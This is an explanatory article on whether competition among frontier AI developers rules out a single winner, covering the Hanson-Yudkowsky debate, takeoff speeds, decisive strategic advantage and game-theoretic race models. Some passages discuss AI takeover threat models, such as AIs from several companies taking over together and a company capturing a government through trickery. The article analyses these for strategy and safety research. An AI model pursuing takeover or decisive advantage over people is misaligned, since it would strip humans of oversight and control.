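# Many AI developers or a single winner: what competition at the frontier means for strategy and the AI race

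## The claim that competition among developers rules out a single winner

A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Some people expect one project to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people, and then pull so far ahead that no rival can catch up. Others reply that many developers keep releasing models of similar ability, so no lead lasts and there is no race to win.

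David Sacks, a technology investor who was then the White House's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, argued against a runaway winner in a post on X on 9 August 2025. He wrote that "Doomer narratives" had wrongly predicted that the leading model would improve itself, leave its competitors behind and soon become a superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in nearly every intellectual field. Sacks instead saw leading models with similar scores on benchmarks (standard tests of ability), companies overtaking one another with each new version, and models growing more specialised. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* took his main point to be that one model dominating all the others now looked far-fetched. Sacks counted five major American companies at the frontier but did not name them, and Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump’s AI czar plants flag in ‘doomer’ debate*, listed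 eight that might qualify.

The forecast in the post came from the entrepreneur Balaji Srinivasan, whom Sacks quoted. In *AI is polytheistic, not monotheistic*, Srinivasan observes that "many models from many factions" have converged on similar capabilities, with no huge gap between the best and the rest. He concludes that "we should expect a balance of power between various human/AI fusions" rather than one dominant AGI that destroys humanity. He speaks of fusions because he thinks AI amplifies the person who uses it and cannot yet set complex goals or properly check its own work. Healthcare Economist's *AI Quotation* quoted the essay on 4 August 2025. A balance of power need not be peaceful, and in an earlier podcast interview, Cognitive Revolution's *Balaji Srinivasan on Polytheistic AI, Human-AI Symbiosis, and Prospects for AI Control*, Srinivasan imagined every group having its own AI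 god and foresaw "war of the gods".

The economist Tyler Cowen reprinted Sacks's post in full on the blog Marginal Revolution under the title *David Sacks is correct*. Cowen was pleased with GPT-5, OpenAI's new model, but thought it counted against the more extreme scenarios, both utopian and destructive. He found the replies to Sacks "rather unconvincing" but added no argument of his own.

Sacks cautioned that the AI race is "highly dynamic so this could change" and that the market might shrink to a few players once the current investment boom ends.

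### The outcome in dispute

Two of the terms people use to discuss a single winner come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other resources large enough for its holder to dominate the world. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, such as a government, a company or an AI system.

The most feared route to a single winner is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research faster, so a small lead grows into a very large one. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff takes days to months, and a slow one takes years or more. Sacks was arguing against the idea of a fast takeoff, but he also described in the post a more familiar danger, an alliance of corporate and state power that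 uses AI for censorship and control. He considered this the most likely bad outcome and thought that several strong private companies would make it harder to bring about.

*AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (Beren, 2026) describes the rival pictures most fully. In "AI monotheism", one AGI ends up controlling everything, while in "AI polytheism", many AIs of roughly equal power coexist, at least for a long period. Polytheism ranges from an oligopoly of a few AIs to a vast population of them trading and competing. Today's frontier, with its handful of companies, looks much more like the oligopoly.

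Part of the disagreement is over what AGI means. As Asia Times noted, some researchers mean human-level performance on all cognitive tasks, while others define AGI by its economic effect. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, describe it as a hypothetical AI that could outthink the smartest humans. Srinivasan applies the term to models that already exist, writing that "there is no AGI, there are many AGIs". If that usage is right, AGI has arrived and nobody has monopolised it. On the stricter definitions, AGI did not yet exist when Srinivasan wrote, so competition among the many frontier developers of 2025 could not show how they would fare after one of them built it.

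### The argument in five steps

Set out in order, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. Several developers have models at or near the frontier, the highest level of AI capability reached so far.
2. When one developer releases a better model, others soon match it. The time they need to reach the same level is the lag.
3. So no developer's lead will last.
4. So no lead will become decisive.
5. So "winning the race" is the wrong aim, and policy must address many developers at once.

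Sacks's and Srinivasan's observations are about the public frontier, which counts only released models. Developers also use internal models, which they have not released, and benchmark tables usually leave these out.

The technology writer Ramez Naam made the same case at more length in early 2026, in *Common AI Narratives are Wrong (Video and Part 1)*. Naam counted 14 changes in which company had the most capable model on benchmarks over twelve months, including four in the four weeks from mid-November to mid-December 2025. Four companies traded the lead. Naam also wrote that no AI company had shown it could turn a lead in capability, market share or usage into faster progress. The argument that no lead will become decisive because no lead lasts depends on this premise, since a developer might otherwise use even a few months in front to lengthen its lead.

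Writers who accept the first four steps draw different policy conclusions from them. Naam concludes that because people almost anywhere can get models better than the best of a few months earlier, nobody can realistically monopolise AI or make it safe by strictly controlling what models can do. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) uses the same reasoning to argue against the American policy of racing China. Arbel and Tokson, both law professors, point out that AI development has no fixed endpoint and that knowledge leaks, so a leader who speeds up often speeds up its competitors too. They think an American lead is worth having much as a lead in any other global industry is, so it doesn't justify exempting AI from the cost-benefit analysis that governments apply to drugs or cars.

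Sacks never took the fifth step. In the August 2025 post, he praised competition because it "helps America win the AI race". The two positions are consistent because the post is about companies and the race is between countries. Five American firms can be level with one another while all five are well ahead of China. To conclude from competition among companies that no country will win, one must also assume that developers in more than one country are near the frontier.

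By July 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3, which beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding. Sacks had welcomed American developers catching up with one another, but this result worried him. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reported that Sacks, by then co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, called it "concerning" and warned that heavy regulation "is how you lose the AI race".

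### From record to forecast

The first two steps describe the past, and anyone can check them against release dates and test scores. The third and fourth are predictions about what the world will look like, and in Srinivasan's passage they begin at the words "So we should expect".

Sacks made the same argument in a parenthesis, writing that leapfrogging "shouldn't be possible if one achieves rapid take-off". If a fast takeoff had begun by August 2025, the leader would have pulled far ahead, but companies were still overtaking one another. This shows that no fast takeoff had begun by then, but not that none would begin later. Someone who expects takeoff to start only when AI can do most AI research by itself would also have expected close competition before that point.

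The fourth step does not follow from the third alone, since a short lead can be decisive if enough happens during it. Beren says that for a leader to run away from the field, capability must double in much less time than separates it from its closest competitor. Beren leans weakly against expecting this, but admits to a lot of fundamental uncertainty. Even a long lead may not be decisive, since it may bring the leader only sales.

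Srinivasan's forecast also depends on the limits of the AI of 2025, which was expensive to run and needed people to prompt it and check its output. Srinivasan allowed that developers might overcome these limits, and some of the limits have since eased. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* credits coding agents, programs that write and test software with little supervision, with accelerating AI research and development. It says Anthropic's lead was especially strong in these agents, and that in late 2025 and early 2026 insiders were close to a consensus that the company had pulled ahead in the areas that mattered. In those same months, Naam denied that any company had shown it could turn a lead into faster progress. Both accounts can be true, because a lead in coding agents may take time to improve the next model.

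Even the number of developers in the first step is unsettled. Fortune's *AI's three body problem* (August 2026) described Meta and xAI as still fielding increasingly capable models alongside Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. *AI巨头喊放慢，是在跟美国政府讨价还价*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reported an interview in which Sacks called Anthropic and OpenAI a duopoly, ahead in market share, revenue growth and model capability. That is close to the consolidation Sacks had allowed for in 2025. A balance of power is still possible with two leaders, but a single failure or merger could end it.

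### Three things called decentralised

Sacks found AI capabilities "more decentralized than many predicted", and Srinivasan calls AI "empirically decentralizing". People use "decentralized" to describe three conditions that can exist independently.

The five-step argument requires many firms at the frontier. This doesn't imply that anyone else has access to the models, because all of those firms may keep their models on their own servers and sell only the answers.

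Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Sacks expected such models to offer 80 to 90 per cent of the capability at 10 to 20 per cent of the cost, and Naam put the best of them perhaps three months behind the best closed models. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights eleven days after releasing the model. Once a model's weights are public, a government can no longer withdraw it or decide who uses it, so open weights matter most to the fifth step. Followers can also learn from closed models through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy part of its ability.

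A developer can split the training of one model among computers at many sites instead of gathering them in one data centre. One company can do this without sharing control with anyone. Spreading out the training changes how easily an outsider could find or stop it.

The first two conditions can advance while training becomes more concentrated. In Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak observes that AI systems and the data centres that house them are growing, because more intelligence takes more computing power, data and electricity. Barak wants dispersed power as much as Sacks does, but worries that concentration could be the "default path", since few parties can afford such systems. Barak thinks people, institutions and legislators would have to choose a decentralised future. Whether they should is a separate question, and Beren notes that most writers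 have thought a world of many AIs even harder to keep aligned with human interests than a world with one, because competition may favour the AIs that care least about people.

### Four meanings of "winning"

In July 2025, President Trump declared at an event called "Winning the AI Race" that America would win. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) describes a race with "no clear prize or finish line". Kahl and Mitre count five races between the United States and China, including a race to the bottom on safety that both should avoid. Most talk of winning refers to one of four things.

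The simplest meaning of winning is reaching a threshold first, usually AGI. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) attributes this idea to national security circles, which picture a sprint to a clear finish line. It proposes a marathon instead, in which the goal is to spread AI through the economy. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, describes a stronger belief behind Washington's strategy, that whoever crosses the line first gains a permanent advantage. But a country could get there first without staying ahead. Gwern, in *winning arms races*, supposes that the United States gets AGI a year or two before China and asks, "Then what?" Other countries would then know that AGI is possible and much of how to build it, and would hurry to build their own.

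For a company, winning means leading the market in customers and revenue. Even investors may prefer several winners of this kind. An investor who held stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that a single dominant lab would be the greater worry, in part because large customers need to shop around (*AI's endless game of thrones*, 2026). Amazon, an early backer of Anthropic, also sells access to OpenAI's models.

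By winning, governments more often mean spreading their country's technology most widely. In Washington Examiner's *White House AI czar says US must outcompete China in technology innovation*, Sacks said that if American companies had, say, 80 per cent of the world market in five years, "it means we won". According to CIO Dive, he saw three parts to such a win: out-innovating the competition, building the most infrastructure and developing the biggest ecosystem. In Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025), Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser for AI, applied the test to chips, models and applications together and said that "the metric is market share". He suggested counting the tokens, or small pieces of text, that models process, although Chinese usage is hard to measure. Winning in this sense differs from commercial success, even though market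 share is used to measure both. A developer that gives away an open-weight model may earn little from it even if half the world builds on it. Equality among models doesn't settle who wins in this sense either, because price, chips and trade policy also determine what people adopt.

The fourth step rules out winning in the sense of lasting dominance. Arbel and Tokson argue that a country could achieve lasting military dominance only by permanently disabling its competitor, through conquest, destruction or a credible threat of annihilation, and that politicians who promise to win the race ought to say so if that is what they intend. Lasting economic dominance would not require war. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) defines its title term as a state of competition in which capability, deployment and investment feed one another, widening the gap until the follower can no longer contest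 the leader's position. Recursive self-improvement could produce this advantage, but Sytsma also finds other routes: widespread use can supply data that improves the models, and profits can pay for more hardware. A market leader could therefore become permanently dominant even from a modest initial lead.

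## Theoretical arguments about whether one project could pull far ahead

People had worked out nearly all the arguments on both sides before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Most of the disagreement is about how much of a leading project's progress comes from its own work, which it can keep secret, and how much comes from work that its rivals can use too.

### From a self-improving machine to a single winner

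The mathematician I. J. Good described the basic mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

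Good compared machines with people, not one project with another. To conclude that the first project to build such a machine would leave its rivals behind, we must also assume that the rivals still rely on human researchers during the intelligence explosion.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about that step on a blog in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts ("foom" is slang for very rapid self-improvement). Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which develops a set of tools that each help improve the others. UberTool keeps its main improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that the company had even a tiny chance of doing this.

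He thought the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying it. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the tools never made the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed.

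Yudkowsky thought human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not for two reasons. The first was a difference in what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its further work. Engelbart's tools helped his engineers but did not change their brains, whereas an AI that can redesign itself improves the system that does the designing. The second reason was that earlier wins make later ones easier.

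Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) argues that the answer depends on how long takeoff lasts compared with the leading project's head start over the next one. If takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before the second one starts. If it lasts years or decades, several projects will go through it at the same time, and none may ever get far enough ahead to dominate the rest. A takeoff lasting some months could go either way. On this reasoning, a three-month lead matters far more if takeoff lasts two weeks than if it lasts ten years.

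Bostrom also described a "crossover", the point after which a system improves mainly through its own work. Before the crossover, a project's progress depends heavily on outside advances such as published research and better chips, much of which its rivals can also use. After it, most of the progress comes from inside the project.

Yudkowsky still expects a single dominant AI. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *More Was Possible*, a review in the magazine Asterisk, objected that the book hardly defends its account of how superintelligence would arise. According to the review, the book assumes that the danger will be one AI that no other system can monitor or counter, and that this AI will improve its own code so well that the amount of hardware it has hardly matters. The case for a single winner depends heavily on the hardware assumption. If research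 still needs large numbers of chips, a leader with better ideas but no more chips than its rivals will find it much harder to pull far ahead.

### Innovation that spreads

Hanson drew the opposite lesson from Engelbart. He doubted that Engelbart would have done much better even if he had travelled forward in time to see modern software, because most tools need not only a few key insights but also "thousands of small insights", which usually build up across a large community of makers and users. A project that works in secret gives up most of that help. Hanson expected AI developers to trade parts and ideas as other industries do, so that an improvement made in one place would soon raise productivity in many others. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares his view to the Industrial Revolution, in which gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways,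 with no single moment when industrialisation happened.

Hanson also listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor finishes ahead of the others. Leads grow when past wins bring more resources or when quality depends on a few crucial choices. They shrink when information leaks and when competitors share standards or need inputs from one another. Yudkowsky accepted the list after Hanson reworded a sentence, and added recursivity to it. So the two agreed on most of the factors but disagreed about how strong each would be for AI. Hanson's historical evidence was mixed. Our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, whereas farming and industry spread to many societies, mainly, he thought, because information had begun to leak much more easily.

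One item on the list bears directly on what David Sacks observed in August 2025. Hanson wrote that with more competitors, the best one beats the second best by less, though it beats the average by more. We should therefore expect some bunching at the top among five strong companies, whatever happens later.

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano made a different argument against a sudden winner. He reasoned that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so someone will build a slightly worse AGI first. That AI would already transform the world, producing growth almost as fast and military power almost as great as an incredibly intelligent AI would. The first project to build the better version would then face rivals and governments that already had something nearly as strong.

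Christiano's "slow" takeoff is very fast by ordinary standards. He defined it as one in which world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, whereas at 3 per cent a year doubling takes about 23 years.

*Soft-hard takeoff* separates two questions that this definition treats as one, namely whether the world changes dramatically before takeoff and how fast takeoff then goes. Someone could agree with Christiano about the first and with Yudkowsky about the second. In that case, *Soft-hard takeoff* suggests, Christiano's reason for not expecting a single winner is that the runners-up would have AI almost as capable as the leader's and could fight back fairly effectively. This argument works only if slightly worse AI is also only slightly less powerful. In a winner-take-all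 contest, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in an opponent's defences, a small difference in skill can decide who wins.

Christiano's forecast has since become much more alarming. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Christiano now expects very rapid progress, thinks AIs could take over within six to twelve months, and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. If explosive growth followed on that schedule, takeoff would count as fast by his 2018 definition, since world output has not doubled in the past four years. But he doesn't necessarily expect a single winner, because AIs built by several companies could take over together.

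Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, questioned whether advanced AI would be a single agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) he described a large collection of AI services, each doing a limited job such as translating, designing a chip or testing code. Some of the services would do AI research and improve both the others and one another. AI could then improve itself recursively as an industry, without any single system rewriting itself and pulling far ahead.

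In the post that Marginal Revolution reprinted, Sacks similarly predicted a division of labour between general models and specialised applications, with many products solving "last mile" problems rather than one superintelligence capturing all the value. Drexler's picture is a stronger argument against a single dominant agent than against a single dominant owner, because a company could build a complete set of research services, sell none of them, and pull ahead just as it might with one very capable agent.

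### Kokotajlo's argument and its flaw

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that one project could win even if Christiano was right. He accepted Christiano's prediction that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. In that case, he put the chance that a single project or AI would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30 per cent or more.

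He began with military history, where he thought that on several occasions in the past 300 years the strongest country could have conquered the entire world of thirty years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and he imagined the Germany of 1939 arriving in 1910 and wreaking havoc. If everything happens 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 3 to 0.3 years should be worth as much as a thirty-year lead was then. The German example overstates the advantage, since the army of 1939 depended on trade and supplies that the world of 1910 could not have provided.

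Kokotajlo then used a simple model to explain how a project might get so far ahead. In the model, every project can use all public innovations plus those it has discovered and kept private, so the project with the most private innovations has the most to work with. Once innovations also speed up research, that project produces new ones faster than any other project and its lead grows, even though the rest of the world combined innovates far more.

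He expected research to speed up much more than leaks and spying, because people and their institutions would change little. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project but still made its first bomb four years after the United States did. He also thought a leader could survive without selling its innovations, since investors already let AI companies run for years without a profit. He predicted that the leading companies would "go quiet" early in the transition.

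He imagined a one-year lead narrowing to six months and said this would be like a lead of 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution, but by his own rule the figure should be 5 to 50 years. Six months would equal the thirty years he thought decisive only if progress were at least 60 times faster.

Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake. In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* ("DSA" is decisive strategic advantage), he explained that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If all projects keep all their ideas to themselves, they are like two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between the cars grows, but the second is always three seconds behind.

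If only 10 per cent of the leader's new ideas are its own and the other 90 per cent are public, most of its acceleration comes from ideas that speed up its rival equally. The leader then gets slightly further ahead in technological progress, but its lead measured in time shrinks dramatically. Keeping a three-year lead through such a takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century. Kokotajlo concluded that the original argument was wrong and now supported nearly the opposite conclusion, because a widely shared takeoff makes a decisive advantage unlikely.

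Kokotajlo still thought that in a takeoff lasting several years, a company doing 30 per cent of the strategically important research at the start would probably have enough for a decisive advantage. Christiano had told him that a major country might well pull ahead and win a war easily, but that a company would not. Kokotajlo replied that a company needn't fight a government if it can take control of one through lobbying, activism and some trickery.

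A commenter asked whether the power to dominate might depend on the lead in ideas after all. Kokotajlo answered "maybe" and agreed that his model was crude. The choice of measure matters less than it seems, because both leads depend on the share of progress that a project can keep to itself. When projects keep everything secret, the lead in ideas grows large and the lead in time holds steady. When nearly everything is public, the lead in ideas grows only slightly and the lead in time collapses.

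### What a three-month lag is worth

The same distinction makes it possible to convert a lag into a gap in capability. If one unit is a month of progress at the old speed, the gap is the speed of research multiplied by the lag. A follower three months behind at the old speed is therefore three units behind.

If research becomes ten times faster for both projects and the follower stays three months behind, the gap grows to 30 months of progress at the old speed. The gap grows because the leader speeds up first. If each project accelerates when its AI reaches a certain level, the leader makes 30 months' worth of progress in the three months that the follower, still moving at the old speed, needs to reach that level. Both then move equally fast, and the gap stays at 30 months' worth.

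The answer changes if the lag shrinks too.

| How the tenfold speed-up arrives | Lag | Gap, in months of progress at the old speed |
|---|---|---|
| It has not started | 3 months | 3 |
| Each project speeds up on reaching the same level | 3 months | 30 |
| The same, but the follower also learns to copy faster | 1 month | 10 |
| Both projects speed up on the same day | about 9 days | 3 |

In the last row, the follower has the same ground to make up as before but covers it ten times faster. This would happen if the acceleration came from a tool that anyone could buy or a published method, as in Kokotajlo's example of the wind. The gap stays the same size only if the lag shrinks by the same factor as research speeds up.

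OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, roughly thirty months apart. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment* (2025) quotes a user, Peter Gostev, who tried to compare current models with an early GPT-4 and struggled to find any interesting task that the old model could do. A lead that long would be a huge commercial advantage. Whether it would also be a decisive strategic advantage depends on what the leading and trailing models can do. A company with GPT-5 could not have conquered a world that had GPT-4.

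The lag still matters after the conversion, because it is the time the leader has to use its advantage before the follower reaches the same level. A nine-day lag is too short for the leader to build factories, make weapons or win over a government. In the second row, the leader has three months and a gap ten times as large.

All of these cases assume that both sides eventually speed up equally. If only the leader sped up, the gap would grow by nine months of progress every month. Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that feedback from automated research could be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, which would make differences in speed between projects more dangerous.

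### Whether leapfrogging rules out a takeoff

The leapfrogging that Sacks pointed to shows at most that no rapid takeoff had begun by August 2025, and even that conclusion needs two further assumptions.

The first assumption is that takeoff is short compared with the lag between projects. In Bostrom's intermediate case, a second project can begin its own takeoff before the first has finished. If the second project then has a better method or more chips, it can overtake the leader during takeoff, and companies would leapfrog one another faster than ever.

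The other assumption is that released models show how far each company has got. Mowshowitz disputed this in August 2025, replying to Sacks and others in Washington who took GPT-5 as a sign that AGI was no longer a near-term concern. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the company could have made another giant model but was short of chips, so it had tried to keep GPT-5 cheap to run. GPT-5 therefore reflected what OpenAI chose to sell as well as the limit of what it could build. Mowshowitz added that a company with an exceptional model for coding and research, and easy access to capital, might not want to release the model quickly, because competitors could copy it and use it in their own research.

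Mowshowitz acknowledged that releasing the coding agent Claude Code had brought Anthropic revenue, market share and a higher valuation, and had helped it recruit. A company that kept its best model secret would give up these benefits. Still, a company could pull ahead with unreleased models while its public models and a rival's kept overtaking each other.

Yudkowsky's prediction is also about much more capable systems than those of August 2025. He has written that he is confident of an explosion once AI is well above the level of John von Neumann, one of the most gifted mathematicians of the twentieth century, and less sure the further AI is below that level. Close competition among weaker models is therefore little reason to prefer his theory, Hanson's or Christiano's, since it fits all three about equally well.

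Clustering counts against one older version of the single-winner story, in which a small team discovers a secret principle of intelligence. I. J. Good thought that designers of an ultraintelligent machine would first need to understand more about the human brain, human thought or both, and one group might have made such a discovery alone. If progress had depended on secrets of that kind, rival companies could hardly have kept matching one another's models within months. Yudkowsky has conceded that deep learning, the method behind today's models, advanced faster and earlier than the view he defended against Hanson had implied. The remaining version of the story requires only a leader whose AI does most of its research and whose results stay in-house.

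Telling the theories apart requires tracking both the lag between developers and the speed of progress as AI takes over more of the research. Suppose progress becomes twice as fast. If Hanson is right and most advances spread, a three-month lag should fall to about six weeks, leaving the gap in capability unchanged. If leaders keep their advances to themselves, the lag may stay at three months, which would double the gap. Rivals would then be three months behind on benchmarks both before and after the speedup, which would look like stable competition even though the leader was pulling away. A lag that lengthened while progress sped up would be stronger evidence for a single winner. The comparison should include models that companies have not released.

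Anthropic's lead in coding agents offers some early evidence. Having the best research tool gave Anthropic a chance to widen its advantage, but OpenAI stayed close. Second Thoughts reported that the race had become more even and that many people rated OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on par with Anthropic's Opus 4.7. This fits Hanson's view better than Yudkowsky's, but the evidence is weak because people were still doing much of the research and the comparison covers only models on sale.

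Stronger evidence may come soon. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said that early in 2026 he would probably have put superintelligence most of a decade away. By November he thought that AI might match the best human AI researchers within months or a couple of years. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects automation to compress so much progress into one year that AI will equal the best human experts in every field by 2030. Later that month he interviewed Kokotajlo and the economist Ege Erdil in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion that would produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029 at above 50 per cent, and Erdil put it at around 20 per cent.

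## Mathematical models of technology races with several competitors

Hanson, Yudkowsky and Kokotajlo argued about how far ahead one project could get. Game theorists study what competitors do to get ahead, especially how much safety they give up. They write down each competitor's choices and rewards, then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no competitor can gain by changing only its own. Such a model can show which assumptions lead to danger, but not whether they are true of AI.

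### A race in which teams can skimp on safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, built a model that several later papers extend. In it, n teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, always wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, regardless of the losers' precautions.

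A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival builds a working AI, a team gets 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it finds losing as bad as a disaster. The parameter μ measures how much skill matters. When μ is small, a team can overtake almost any rival by cutting its own precautions.

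How much safety the teams choose depends on what they know. If no team knows any team's capability, even its own, all teams choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team then cuts its safety by a small ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to it and a rival's win is worth (1 − e)s, so it gains es each time it wins instead of a rival. The cut also lowers its expected payoff by ε/n, because it would have won one time in n anyway and is now less safe when it does. The expected gain, esε/μ, equals this loss when s = μ/(en).

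If each team knows only its own capability x, the same reasoning gives s = x/D, where D = 1 + e(n − 1), so weaker teams take bigger risks. If everyone knows everyone's capability, only the gap Δ between the best two teams matters. The leader chooses s = Δ/e, the highest level of safety at which the runner-up has no reason to undercut it. In all three cases, s is at most 1. Averaging over the possible capabilities gives the chance of disaster.

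| What each team knows | Risk when μ is small | Risk when μ is larger |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 − μ/(en), for μ < en | 0 |
| Its own capability | 1 − nμ/((n + 1)D), for μ < D | Dⁿ/((n + 1)μⁿ) |
| Everyone's capability | 1 − μ/((n + 1)e), for μ < e | 1 − μ/((n + 1)e) + (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/((n + 1)eμⁿ) |

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, with μ = 1 and enmity at its maximum of 1. Both capabilities are public, and the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, which gives it a score of 0.3. The other team can then win by dropping its own safety to 0.19, for a score of 0.31. It will do so because losing is worth nothing to it, while winning gives it a 19 per cent chance of success. To prevent this, the leader must cut its safety to 0.3, which raises its score to 0.5. The other team could only equal that score by taking no precautions, so the leader wins, but with a 70 per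 cent chance of disaster.

If each team knows only its own capability, the same two teams choose safety levels of 0.4 and 0.25. The stronger team wins, and the risk is 60 per cent. If neither team knows either capability, both choose 0.5 and the risk is 50 per cent. Halving enmity to 0.5 lowers the risk to 40 per cent when both teams know both capabilities, 47 per cent when each knows only its own, and 0 per cent when neither team knows either.

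### Whether more competitors make a race more dangerous

The formulas give these average risks when μ = 1:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.1 | 0% | 39% | 10% |
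| 5 teams, e = 0.1 | 0% | 40% | 22% |

When capabilities are all public or all unknown, extra teams usually raise the risk and never lower it. When each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can lower the risk if skill matters enough, because only weak teams take risks and a large field seldom has a weak winner. The benefit is small, though. At an enmity of 0.5, five teams are safer than two only when μ, the importance of skill, is above about 3.8, and by then the risk is only about 5 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues write that at low μ more teams "will certainly worsen the situation", but by their own formula three teams are slightly safer than two when enmity is below one seventh.

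Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that more firms make the race riskier. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit firms whether or not they took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies similar logic to two identical players. If a rival's AI would be just as dangerous as a player's own, the shared catastrophe does not affect that player's decision whether to wait.

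In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) had earlier reached the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. In Polborn's model, each developer decides how loosely to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but if any developer passes an unknown threshold, everyone suffers a catastrophe. A developer's chance of winning is proportional to its strength raised to a power d, which measures how decisive an advantage is. If d is 3, a developer 10 per cent stronger than its only rival has odds of winning of about 4 to 3. If d is 30, its odds are about 17 to 1.

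Let N be the number of developers, and let v be the value of the prize to whichever of them wants it most, when a catastrophe costs 1. If every step towards looser restrictions adds the same risk, the chance of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium is

1 / [1 + N(N + v) / ((N − 1)dv)].

When the prize is worth a tenth of the loss from catastrophe, the risk of catastrophe at d = 3 is 6.7 per cent with two developers and 4.5 per cent with five. At d = 30, it is 42 per cent with two and 32 per cent with five. A single developer would take no risk because it has nobody to beat, so the risk is highest with two. These figures are best cases, because it is always also an equilibrium for every developer to be totally reckless.

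Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, reaches the usual result with a different model. Labs choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Faster research improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of every lab. In the model, the chance of catastrophe is 53 per cent with two labs, 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four or five. Gan took the figure for three labs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and calculated the others from it, so the upward trend matters more than the percentages.

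Polborn and Gan disagree because they combine the developers' risks differently. In Polborn's model, only the most reckless developer's risk matters, so a developer that takes more risk than the rest raises the total by the full difference. With more rivals, the same extra risk is less likely to win the prize, so developers are less tempted to take it. In Gan's main model, the risks add up and each of N labs contributes only an Nth of the total, so each has less reason to hold back as N grows. Polborn's assumption suits a danger that appears once any AI passes a certain level of capability, while Gan's suits a series of separate accidents that could happen at any lab.

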